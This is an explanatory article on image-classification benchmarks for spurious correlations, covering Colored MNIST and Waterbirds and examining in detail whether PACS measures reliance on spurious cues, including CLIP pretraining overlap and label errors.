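# Benchmarks for spurious correlations built from existing image datasets

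## Spurious correlations and the test sets that expose them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cow" or "camel", to a picture. Nearly all current ones are neural networks. Developers train the network on many labelled pictures by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The training doesn't specify which part of a picture made the label correct. If the cows in the training pictures mostly stand on grass and the camels mostly stand on sand, the ground predicts the label nearly as well as the animal does, and the network may classify the ground instead. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives this as a thought experiment, in which the network does well in training but then fails on easy pictures of cows because the cows are on a beach.

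The ground here is a spurious cue, something in the image that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. The animal's shape is a core feature, a part or property of the object that makes the label correct. The association between cue and label is the spurious correlation. Researchers also use the terms shortcut learning and Clever Hans behaviour, the latter after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, *The Clever Hans Mirage*, 2026).

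Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other, but machine learning has moved away from this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found very few papers that define the term causally. Most authors object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails on new data, because a person would not use it, or because it does social harm. The relevance criterion fits most image benchmarks, and it depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting bird photographs by habitat, where the background is the core feature and the bird is the spurious cue.

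### Why ordinary training favours the cue

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network settings θ that make the average error over all *n* training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the network's answer moves away from the label. Every image has equal weight. Suppose that 99.5% of the training images are bias-aligned, meaning that the cue points to the right label, and the other 0.5% are bias-conflicting, meaning that it points to a wrong one. A network that has learned only the cue is already right on 199 of every 200 images. The remaining loss comes from the bias-conflicting images, and a large network can remove it by memorising those few images. A network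 that recognised the animal perfectly would have a slightly lower loss than one that used only the cue, so the formula does not favour the cue in principle. The network comes to rely on the cue because it learns the cue sooner, and little loss is then left to drive it to learn the animal.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, showed that the harm from a spurious correlation depends heavily on whether the cue is easier to learn than the task. They coloured MNIST, a standard dataset of grey handwritten digits, so that each digit had its own usual colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When they made colour the task and digit the cue, the score was 99.97%, with almost no drop, although the correlation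 was equally strong. The order of learning was consistent with this. When the cue was easier to learn, the loss on bias-aligned images (those that follow the correlation) fell quickly towards zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images (those that break it) rose before it fell.

Three things therefore decide how much damage a cue does, and Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, list them: how often cue and label occur together, how easily the model can detect the cue, and how hard the intended target is. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive an inequality with the same ingredients from a simplified model of training. The network learns the cue faster at the start whenever

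$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^{c}$$

where α is the share of bias-aligned images and the two βs are the strengths of the cue and of the core feature. In a balanced training set α is 0.5, the left side is zero, and the cue has no head start. At 95% the cue counts for nine tenths of its strength.

Researchers are less sure what makes a cue easy, but its size in the image seems to matter. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew pictures containing a large circle and a smaller square, whose colours each hinted at the label. A ResNet-18, a common image network, relied on the circle even when its colour was the less reliable hint. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why networks rely on them so often.

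*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends on two inputs in combination, while a third input almost always matches the label on its own. It proves that the network learns to use the third input first, and that its growing reliance on this input then suppresses learning of the combination. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. The theorem requires the share of those examples to shrink towards zero as well, so it covers only extreme correlations.

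### The same classifier on three test sets

In the cows and camels example with 10,000 pictures, 99.5% are bias-aligned. A group is the set of all images that share one label and one value of the cue, so two classes and two kinds of ground make four groups. A classifier could look only at the ground and answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

| Group | Pictures | Answer of the cue-only classifier |
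|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 4,975 | right |
| Camels on sand | 4,975 | right |
| Cows on sand | 25 | wrong |
| Camels on grass | 25 | wrong |

A classifier that uses only the ground has an accuracy equal to the share of bias-aligned images in the test set. It scores 99.5% on a test set with the same make-up as the training set, 50% on a balanced one with equal numbers in all four groups, and 0% on one with only bias-conflicting images. A classifier that ignores the ground and recognises the animal correctly 97% of the time in every group scores 97% on all three. Developers commonly set aside a random part of their collection for testing, which gives a test set with the same make-up as the training set, and there the classifier that uses only the ground scores higher.

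As the number of classes grows, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature scores lower on a balanced test set. Nam and colleagues used ten digits and ten colours, so one image in ten of their balanced set was bias-aligned, and a classifier that used only colour would score 10%. After training on 99.5% bias-aligned data, their ordinary network scored 35.3% on the balanced set and 28.2% on the bias-conflicting images alone. Both scores describe the same behaviour. If the network gets every bias-aligned image right, then a tenth of 100% plus nine tenths of 28.2% is almost exactly 35.3%. Comparing scores across papers therefore requires checking what share of each test set is bias-aligned.

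A single overall score can mislead in other ways. On the balanced cow and camel set, random guessing earns the same 50% as the cue-only rule. A set of bias-conflicting images tells those two apart, but it would give full marks to a classifier that had the cue backwards. The usual remedy is to score each group separately. Write α for the share of group *g* in the data and *P* for the distribution of its images. The average loss is then

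$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_{g} \alpha_g \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

and the worst-group loss is

$$L_{\text{wg}}(\theta) = \max_{g} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$$

ERM minimizes the average loss, in which a group of 25 pictures out of 10,000 has a weight of 0.0025. The worst-group loss does not weight groups by size. The corresponding metric is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the cue-only classifier, it is 0% on any test set that contains all four groups, including the skewed one. But the skewed test set gives an imprecise measurement, because one picture in a group of 25 changes the group's accuracy by four points. Benchmark builders therefore want many more bias-conflicting images than ordinary sampling gives them.

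### Cues that researchers put in

Some benchmarks add a spurious correlation to an existing dataset. The best-known version of Colored MNIST comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who divided the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each digit red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second, and only 10% in the test set. A network trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, while a network given greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test set. Because of the flipped labels, even a network that recognised every digit could expect to score only 75%, so in training colour predicted the label better than the digit did, and it was also easier to learn. Nam and colleagues' version tests a rather different fault. In it, the digit always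 determines the label, so the network goes wrong only because colour is easier to learn.

The images in Waterbirds look more like photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) describe how they made them in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs, using outlines that came with it, and pasted them onto scenes from another collection. The water backgrounds are oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Birds such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all others as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, which gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background. Sagawa and colleagues point out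 that this was possible only because they controlled how the images were made.

Their ERM network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The average stays high because it weights the groups by their training shares, and waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training set. Getting four in ten of them wrong would lower the average by less than half a point. The worst-group accuracy of ERM also depends on how long the network trains. After one pass through the data instead of 300, the same kind of network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Fazla and Hashemi found why by feeding a network the backgrounds and the birds separately. Its response to the background settled much earlier in training than its response to the bird.

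Low worst-group accuracy is evidence that a model relies on a spurious feature, but weaker evidence that it has not learned the intended one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ERM network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that information in its predictions. These networks were pretrained on a large general collection, though Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining on simpler data. In other cases, a network may fail to learn the intended feature. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias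 in Neural Networks* (2020) reports networks that relied exclusively on the simplest feature in artificial data, so that scrambling the other features had no effect on them.

Injected cues allow controlled experiments because the builder knows the cue and its strength, has an exact group label for every image, and can delete the cue and test again. The drawback is that the images don't look like real photographs. *SpurLens* (2025) warns that models that take both images and text may err on Waterbirds because the pictures are synthetic, regardless of the background, although every such model it tested did have a performance gap between the groups. *Spawrious* (2023) raises a similar worry about sketches and corrupted images, and puts photo-realism first among the properties a better benchmark should have. Each construction also covers only one cue, which someone had to think of first. *Escaping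 the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that even newer synthetic datasets with several cues cover few correlations and few tasks.

### Cues that were already there

Other benchmarks are "realistic", meaning that nobody has altered the images and that the cue either arose in the world or became stronger because researchers chose which images to keep. Gulls spend more time near water than woodpeckers do, so any representative sample of photographs would show that correlation. Resampling changes only the frequencies. In a subset of the MetaShift collection, for instance, the training images show dogs with benches and bikes and cats with beds and sofas, while the test images show both animals with shelves. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses this subset alongside Waterbirds. Because researchers chose the strength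 of the correlation in the MetaShift subset, a score on it does not estimate how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

Unaltered photographs keep the lighting, scale and clutter that a model will meet in use, but they give the benchmark's builder little control. Somebody has to label the cue and may label it wrongly. The builder also cannot make more images of rare groups. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues had only 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Other features of the picture vary along with the cue. A cow on a beach may be further away than a cow in a pasture, half hidden, or in harsher light, and any of these could cause a wrong answer.

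Researchers can build these tests from existing images in several ways. They can merge sources that show the same classes in different styles and hold one style back for testing, as in PACS, which uses photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They can resample a single collection by an attribute, as in bFFHQ, a face collection resampled so that gender predicts age. They can choose classes by the features a trained model uses, as in Hard ImageNet, which has fifteen classes for which the model's strongest features are not the object itself. They can search a large collection for images without the usual cue, such as a snorkel with no water around it. Or they can run a classifier over a collection and keep the photographs it gets wrong, as in ImageNet-A. This last method requires no guess about the cue beforehand, so a wrong answer on one of its photographs does not show which cue was responsible,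 or whether there was one.

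## PACS: one set of classes drawn from photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes: dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. The name comes from its four domains, which are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A domain is a set of images with a common source or style. Researchers train a classifier on three of the domains and test it on the fourth, the held-out domain, then repeat this until each domain has been held out once. The usual score is the plain average of the four accuracies.

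The task is called domain generalization. It is stricter than domain adaptation, where the classifier may also train on images from the test domain. Li, Yang and colleagues built PACS for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because they thought existing domain generalization tests were too easy and had too little practical relevance.

### What was wrong with photographs

The main test before PACS was VLCS, which takes photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older collections (Pascal VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech and SUN09) and treats each collection as one domain. The motivation came from Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who showed in 2011 that popular photograph collections differ systematically because the people who assembled them chose and framed pictures differently.

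Li and colleagues objected to this on practical grounds. Photographs are plentiful, so a developer whose classifier fails on one kind of photograph can usually collect more of that kind. Sketches and paintings in a particular style are scarce, so a developer may need a classifier for them that has learned mostly from photographs.

They also found that specialised methods had little advantage over ordinary training on VLCS. They took AlexNet, an older image network pretrained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million web photographs in 1,000 classes), and trained it further on the pooled pictures of three VLCS collections with no special technique. It scored 72.0% on average on the collection left out, while the best earlier specialised method had reached 68.6%. Their own new method reached only 72.1%.

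VLCS is an easy test of domain change, despite the network's 72% accuracy on its five classes, because little of the error comes from changing collections. When Li and colleagues trained and tested networks within a single collection, accuracy was on average only 10.0 points higher than across collections. The network would therefore have lost most of the 28 points without any change of domain.

### Assembling PACS and measuring its gaps

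To get domains that differ more, Li and colleagues looked for classes that several existing sources had in common. Seven classes survived the intersection.

| Domain | Where the pictures came from |
|---|---|
| Photo | Caltech256, Sketchy, Google Images |
| Art painting | Google Images |
| Cartoon | Google Images |
| Sketch | Sketchy, TU-Berlin |

They compared the result with VLCS in two ways. One comparison uses the features of a pretrained network, meaning the list of numbers that the network computes for an image in one of its late layers. Li and colleagues averaged these lists over all the images in a domain and rescaled the average so that its entries were positive and summed to one. Each domain thus became a single probability distribution. The gap between *n* training domains and *m* test domains is

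$$D_{\text{shift}}(D^s, D^t) = \frac{1}{m\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(D^s_i\,\|\,D^t_j)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they move apart, and λ corrects for training domains of unequal size. The gap was clearly larger in PACS than in VLCS. It is a crude measure, since it compares only averages. A domain with more people in it will have different average features from a domain with more horses, even if both consist of photographs.

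The average drop in accuracy, measured as described above for VLCS, was 20.2 points in PACS, about twice the 10.0 in VLCS. Li and colleagues took this drop as the most that a better method could gain, assuming that nothing can do better on a domain than a network trained on that domain. A network with enough pretraining can exceed that limit, as described below.

Their method for closing the gap gives each training domain its own version of the network. Each version's weights are the sum of a part that all domains share and a part specific to that domain. After training, they discard the specific parts and use the shared part on the held-out domain. They also compress the weights, because otherwise the number of learned values would grow with every added domain.

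| Held-out domain | Plain fine-tuning (%) | Method of Li and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 63.30 | 62.86 |
| Cartoon | 63.13 | 66.97 |
| Photo | 87.70 | 89.50 |
| Sketch | 54.07 | 57.51 |
| Average | 67.05 | 69.21 |

The method gained 2.16 points on average and lost slightly on paintings. An older method called uDICA, which used fixed features, also beat plain fine-tuning, with 68.00%. Li and colleagues attributed this mostly to its 91.78% on photos, where it could use features tuned for photographs without altering them. Photos are an odd held-out domain because the network, though trained on none of the PACS photos, has already been trained on over a million photographs from ImageNet. Li and colleagues called this the least useful direction to test, since photographs are already abundant, but it still counts for a quarter of the average.

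### What the shared label set controls

All four domains have the same seven classes, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from a class missing from the training data. But the domains differ in more than style. Every cartoon came from a web image search and every sketch from collections of drawings, so source varies with style. Background does too, and pose, object size and the number of objects may as well. Any of these differences may explain why a network does badly on sketches.

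The shares of the classes also vary. Li and colleagues give only the total number of images, but the counts usually reported for the released files put people at 432 of the 1,670 photos and 160 of the 3,929 sketches. That is 25.9% of one domain and 4.1% of the other. Consider a classifier that recognises people 60% of the time and everything else 90% of the time, in photos and sketches alike. Its accuracy on the photos is

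$$0.259 \times 60\% + 0.741 \times 90\% \approx 82.2\%$$

and the same sum with the sketch shares gives 88.8%. Anyone who saw only these two totals would conclude that the classifier found sketches easier, although it recognises each class equally well in both styles. Reporting accuracy class by class would remove the problem, but the standard PACS score doesn't do this.

Unequal shares also affect training. When paintings or cartoons are held out, the training set includes both photos and sketches. Photos make up 30% of the pictures in these two styles but contain 73% of the people. A network can therefore improve its guesses a little by answering "person" more readily for photos than for sketches. This correlation between style and class is spurious in the full sense, although it is weak and nobody designed it.

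The differences in style matter only if a network can detect them, and networks are good at this. In 2011, Torralba and Efros asked whether a program could name the collection that a photograph came from. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He returned to the question in 2024 with modern networks and large, varied collections, and reported high accuracy, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). A network that can tell apart collections that were all meant to be broad should have no difficulty telling sketches from photographs. When Li and colleagues plotted the features of PACS and VLCS in two dimensions, the PACS pictures formed fairly separate clusters by domain, while the VLCS pictures were mostly mixed.

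### Does a change of style test a spurious correlation?

Every style in PACS contains every class, so apart from the uneven shares, style does not predict the label in training. The test images are in a style that the network never trained on. This differs from the cows and camels example, where the ground predicts the animal in training and then predicts the wrong animal in the test. PACS has no bias-aligned or bias-conflicting images, and no groups over which to compute worst-group accuracy.

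*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) gave names and formulas to this difference. Correlation shift occurs when a feature appears in both training and test images but goes with different labels in each, and diversity shift occurs when a feature appears in only one of the two. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses these terms to sort tests of this kind, and ties correlation shift to spurious correlations that change or reverse at test time.

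Let *z* be a feature that does not determine the label, such as the ground under the animal. Let *p* be its distribution in the training images and *q* its distribution in the test images. Write *S* for the values of *z* that occur in only one of the two, and *T* for the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

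Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either set.

In the cows and camels example, half of the 10,000 training pictures have grass and half have sand. Cows make up 99.5% of the animals on grass, and camels make up 99.5% of those on sand. If the test set has the same split of grass and sand but these two percentages fall to 0.5%, the diversity shift is 0 because no kind of ground is new. The correlation shift is 0.99 because the probability of each label changes by 0.99 on each kind of ground. On a balanced test set it would be 0.495. If every test picture instead shows the animal on snow, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0, because the training and test sets have no kind of ground in common.

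A classifier that looks only at the ground will mislabel a cow on sand in a predictable way if it has learned to associate sand with another animal. If it associates snow with no animal, a cow on snow doesn't lead it to any particular wrong label. It may still misclassify the cow, but so may a classifier that looks at the animal and has trouble with white fur against a white background. Sketches in PACS are like the snow because the style isn't associated with any particular wrong class, so an error on a sketch doesn't show whether the classifier relied on style or had trouble recognizing the object.

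Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues estimated them. They trained a network to classify whether an image came from the training or the test domain, given the image and its label. They then estimated the density of each domain's images in the space of the features this network used, and calculated the two integrals from these densities. In one run on PACS, the diversity shift was between 0.79 and 0.97, depending on the held-out domain. On a version of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and digit reverses, the diversity shift was 0.00 and the correlation shift was about 0.67. They classify PACS as having mainly diversity shift, and Colored MNIST, the photograph collection NICO and a modified CelebA as having mainly correlation shift.

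The formulas behind the estimate assume that each class is equally common in training and test, and Ye and colleagues sampled the images to make this true. Their numbers for PACS therefore leave out the surplus of people among the photos.

They then ran ordinary training and 15 specialised methods on seven benchmarks. None of the 15 did consistently better than ordinary training on both kinds of shift. These are the accuracies (in per cent) of ordinary training and four of the methods:

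| Training method | PACS | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (ordinary training) | 81.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 81.1 | 60.2 | 85.4 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 56.3 | 87.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 | 32.5 | 87.5 |
| RSC | 82.8 | 28.6 | 85.9 |

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization to stop networks from using spurious cues. It doubles the score on Colored MNIST, where the cue is known and reverses, but does slightly worse than ordinary training on PACS. RSC has the best PACS score in the comparison but scores below ordinary training on both of the other benchmarks. If PACS measured reliance on spurious cues, one would expect its ranking to agree at least partly with theirs.

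The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Ye and colleagues used images from the test domain to choose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA, but not for PACS. The results on CelebA also differ little between methods, so even the two benchmarks with correlation shift do not agree very well.

Spurious cues can still play a part when the diversity shift is large. A network may have learned from the training pictures that green ground goes with horses, and some of the drop on sketches could come from losing that cue. But some could come from losing core features, such as an elephant's grey, wrinkled skin, which is missing from a line drawing just as the savannah is. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists both texture and backgrounds among the spurious correlations that networks commonly absorb. Under the definition used here, however, an animal's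 texture is a core feature that is missing from one style. A network that relies on texture has a weakness, because it uses less of the animal than a person would, but this is a different weakness from relying on the ground.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes more direct tests, which change the background, delete or replace the foreground object, or mix backgrounds and objects across classes. Each test alters one thing and leaves the rest alone, whereas PACS changes the whole picture at once.

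### Ordinary training catches up

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, many with results on PACS. The scores were hard to compare because the studies used different networks and different rules for choosing among trained models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote a common test program, DomainBed, and used it to run ordinary training and eight specialised methods on seven benchmarks under the same conditions. Including repetitions, they trained 45,900 networks.

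Ordinary training scored 85.7% on PACS, with 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The best result found in the literature was 84.5%. Within DomainBed, the specialised method CORAL scored 86.0% on PACS, but its lead over ordinary training was well within the error margins. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average across the seven benchmarks.

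Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation explained the good result for ordinary training. Data augmentation means altering the training pictures at random, which here included cropping and flipping them, shifting their colours and turning one in ten grey. They describe it as a way of removing features. For example, a network that sees the same horse in several colours is less likely to rely on colour. If the alterations cancel the cue that fails in the held-out domain, accuracy there goes up. So some of the apparent success of ordinary training may come from augmentation that suits PACS. They didn't measure the contributions separately, and they say other methods might gain from the same improvements.

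The choice among trained models made more difference than the choice of method. Researchers have to pick every method's settings by some measure of success. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used accuracy on unused pictures from the training domains, ordinary training scored 85.7% on PACS. When they left out each training domain in turn and picked the settings that did best on it, the score was 83.3%. When they used accuracy on the held-out domain itself, it was 87.1%. Picking settings this last way defeats the purpose of holding out a domain, and a paper that doesn't explain how its settings were chosen may have done so. The 3.8-point difference between the lowest and highest scores is larger than the gain that Li and colleagues reported for their method in 2017.

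The techniques that helped here were standard ones for raising accuracy on ordinary test sets, a pattern that later became an argument against benchmarks of this type. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that anybody who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small set of labelled cartoons, and that medical images from different hospitals might be a more useful subject. They also question why a network should be able to classify cartoons after training on realistic photographs alone. PACS is a little less demanding than that, because when cartoons are held out, the training pictures still include paintings and sketches. But nobody knows how accurate a network trained on the other domains could be on the held-out one, so it is hard to say whether 78% on cartoons is poor.

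### Are the held-out styles still unseen?

A held-out domain is supposed to be new to the network. Paintings, cartoons and sketches are mostly new to a network pretrained on ImageNet, but not to one pretrained on pictures collected from the whole web. Most of the recent high scores on PACS come from web-pretrained networks.

The usual choice is CLIP, a kind of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has one network for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse" and choosing the closest. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned web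 images. The model scored 97.0% on PACS without being trained on it.

| Network and pretraining | Training on PACS | PACS average (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | Three domains, averaged weights | 36.3 | Teterwak and colleagues |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Three domains, ordinary | 67.05 | Li and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Three domains, ordinary | 81.5 | Ye and colleagues |
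| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Three domains, ordinary | 85.7 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | Three domains, ordinary | 85.2 | Teterwak and colleagues |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | None | 97.0 | Teterwak and colleagues |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | Three domains, best method | 97.2 | Teterwak and colleagues |
| CLIP, LAION-400M | All four domains | 97.2 | Teterwak and colleagues |

The studies differ in details, such as whether they test on all of the held-out domain or 80% of it, but the differences in the table are much too large for these details to matter. Without pretraining, a network learns little about one PACS domain from the other three. The ResNet-50 trained only on PACS reached 36.3%, while guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. Ordinary training on PACS lowers CLIP's accuracy from 97.0% to 85.2%. The best method, which combines MIRO and MPA, mostly prevents this loss.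 MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, and MPA averages the network's weights over the course of training. The result matches that of a model trained on pictures from all four domains, so no gap remains on PACS for a method to close.

Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the PACS pictures and found near matches and some exact duplicates. On a statistical measure of distance, the held-out domain was closer to its nearest neighbours in the pretraining data than to the three PACS domains used for training. CLIP was only slightly more accurate on pictures that were more similar to their nearest match, scoring 97.2% on these and 95.6% on the less similar ones.

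What predicted success better was how well the pretrained model already connected the picture with the right word. Write *u* for CLIP's list of numbers for a picture, and *v* for its list for a phrase with the correct label. The alignment score of the picture is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The score is high when the two lists point in the same direction. Teterwak and colleagues measured it before training on PACS and split the pictures into two groups at a score of 0.21. After training, the best method for each group reached 98.1% on the well-aligned pictures and 87.8% on the others.

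Some of this gap follows from how the data was split, since CLIP was likely to misclassify pictures that it matches poorly with their labels. But that doesn't explain all of it, because DINOv2, a model that learned from images without any text, also showed a gap, scoring 97.1% and 85.0% on the same two parts. The poorly aligned part also contains a disproportionate number of people, so some of the difference between the parts may be a difference between classes.

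They also counted how individual answers changed with CLIPood, another of the leading methods. Among 8,621 well-aligned pictures, training on PACS corrected 70 of zero-shot CLIP's wrong answers but made 179 of its right answers wrong. Among 1,065 poorly aligned pictures, it corrected 62 answers, made 15 wrong, and left 98 wrong. Across both groups, CLIPood made 433 errors, compared with 371 for CLIP without any PACS training. Very little of a 97% score on PACS therefore comes from what the model learned from three styles and carried over to the fourth.

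These results don't show whether CLIP would cope with a style that was absent from its pretraining data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing the style from that data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, renditions (drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified texture) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to make the same distinction. They then ran the classifiers on a version of LAION-400M from which other researchers had removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 million images. At least 7.9% of these, about 16 million, were renditions, and a less cautious setting raised the estimate to 13.9%. The corresponding figures for ImageNet's training set were 0.4% and 1.2%.

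They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images and tested them on variants of ImageNet and on DomainNet, a benchmark like PACS but far larger. One model saw only natural images. For another, they replaced 13 million of these with renditions. After removing misplaced pictures from the test sets, they got these accuracies:

| Pretraining images | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
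|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 57 million at random from the web | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The models are about equally accurate on photographs. On drawings and paintings, the model trained without any is less than half as accurate as the others. The ratio is similar for smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not make up for the missing styles. This is an extrapolation, though, because commercial models learn from far more than 57 million images.

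A 2023 study by some of the same researchers had seemed to point the other way, because CLIP still did well after they removed images that closely resembled the test pictures from the pretraining data. The new count explains why: around 11 million renditions had remained in the data. Removing copies of particular sketches makes little difference as long as millions of other sketches stay in. This fits with Teterwak and colleagues' finding that close matches have a weak effect.

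Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test PACS, but its paintings, cartoons and sketches are the kind of picture that their programs filtered out. CLIP's 97.0% on PACS very likely depends on having seen many such pictures. The score is still a fair measure of how well CLIP recognises a horse in a cartoon, but it isn't evidence that CLIP learned about horses from photographs and used that to recognise the cartoon.

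Researchers disagree about what to do next. According to Teterwak and colleagues, Han Yu and colleagues recommend pretraining without labels in a 2024 paper on evaluating domain generalization, so that information about the classes cannot leak in beforehand. Teterwak and colleagues themselves prefer to keep CLIP, because people use it in practice, and to report accuracy separately for pictures it had not already learned to match with their labels. Mayilvahanan and colleagues control the styles in the pretraining data, which answers the original question most directly but requires training a large model from scratch.

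### Wrong labels and misplaced pictures

At 97% accuracy, errors in the benchmark begin to matter. Teterwak and colleagues noticed that many pictures with very low alignment scores had the wrong label. They sampled up to 100 pictures from each range of scores and checked them by eye. In PACS, 46% of the sampled pictures with scores between 0.05 and 0.10 had the wrong label, compared with 5% of those between 0.10 and 0.15 and none of those between 0.15 and 0.20. They therefore discarded all pictures scoring below 0.15, which removed 3.05% of PACS.

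That percentage includes many correctly labelled pictures with low scores, so it is not the rate of label errors. About 305 pictures fell below the line, and between 5% and 46% of them had a wrong label. That is roughly 15 to 140 pictures, or 0.15% to 1.4% of PACS. Any errors above the line would add to this, though the sample just above it contained none.

For the poorly aligned pictures that remained, a program that uses a language model to describe differences between sets of images listed deer among the painted giraffes, bulls among the painted horses and giraffes among the cartoon horses. These may be label errors, pictures that show several animals, or mistakes by the program.

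DomainNet has more errors of this kind. It contains 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images and sketches. The same rule discarded 7.64% of them. In the ranges below the cutoff, 33% to 65% of the sampled images had a wrong label, which implies errors in roughly 2.5% to 5% of the whole dataset. In the next range up, which Teterwak and colleagues kept, 11% of the sampled images still had a wrong label. VLCS lost the largest share of its images, 12.41%, but its error rates below the cutoff were lower, at 9% to 33%.

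DomainNet also has pictures in the wrong domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked 1,000 images from each of its domains for style.

| DomainNet domain | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| Painting | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| Infograph | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| Clipart | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| Sketch | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| Quickdraw | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

They judged by texture, so they could have counted a very realistic painting as natural, and some of the 101 natural pictures among the paintings may in fact be paintings. Even so, when paintings are the held-out domain, about a tenth of the test pictures look like photographs, and a network can classify these correctly without handling a change of style. When the training set includes real images and the test set includes paintings, some of the supposedly real training images are also renditions. Both errors make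 the held-out score higher than it should be, whereas wrong class labels usually make it lower.

PACS has so few label errors that they hardly affect comparisons between scores of 67% and 86%, or 86% and 97%, but they are a problem when comparing the top recent results. In the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues, three leading methods scored 96.8%, 96.9% and 97.2%, and zero-shot CLIP scored 97.0%. Between 15 and 140 wrong labels among 9,991 pictures could account for differences of that size.

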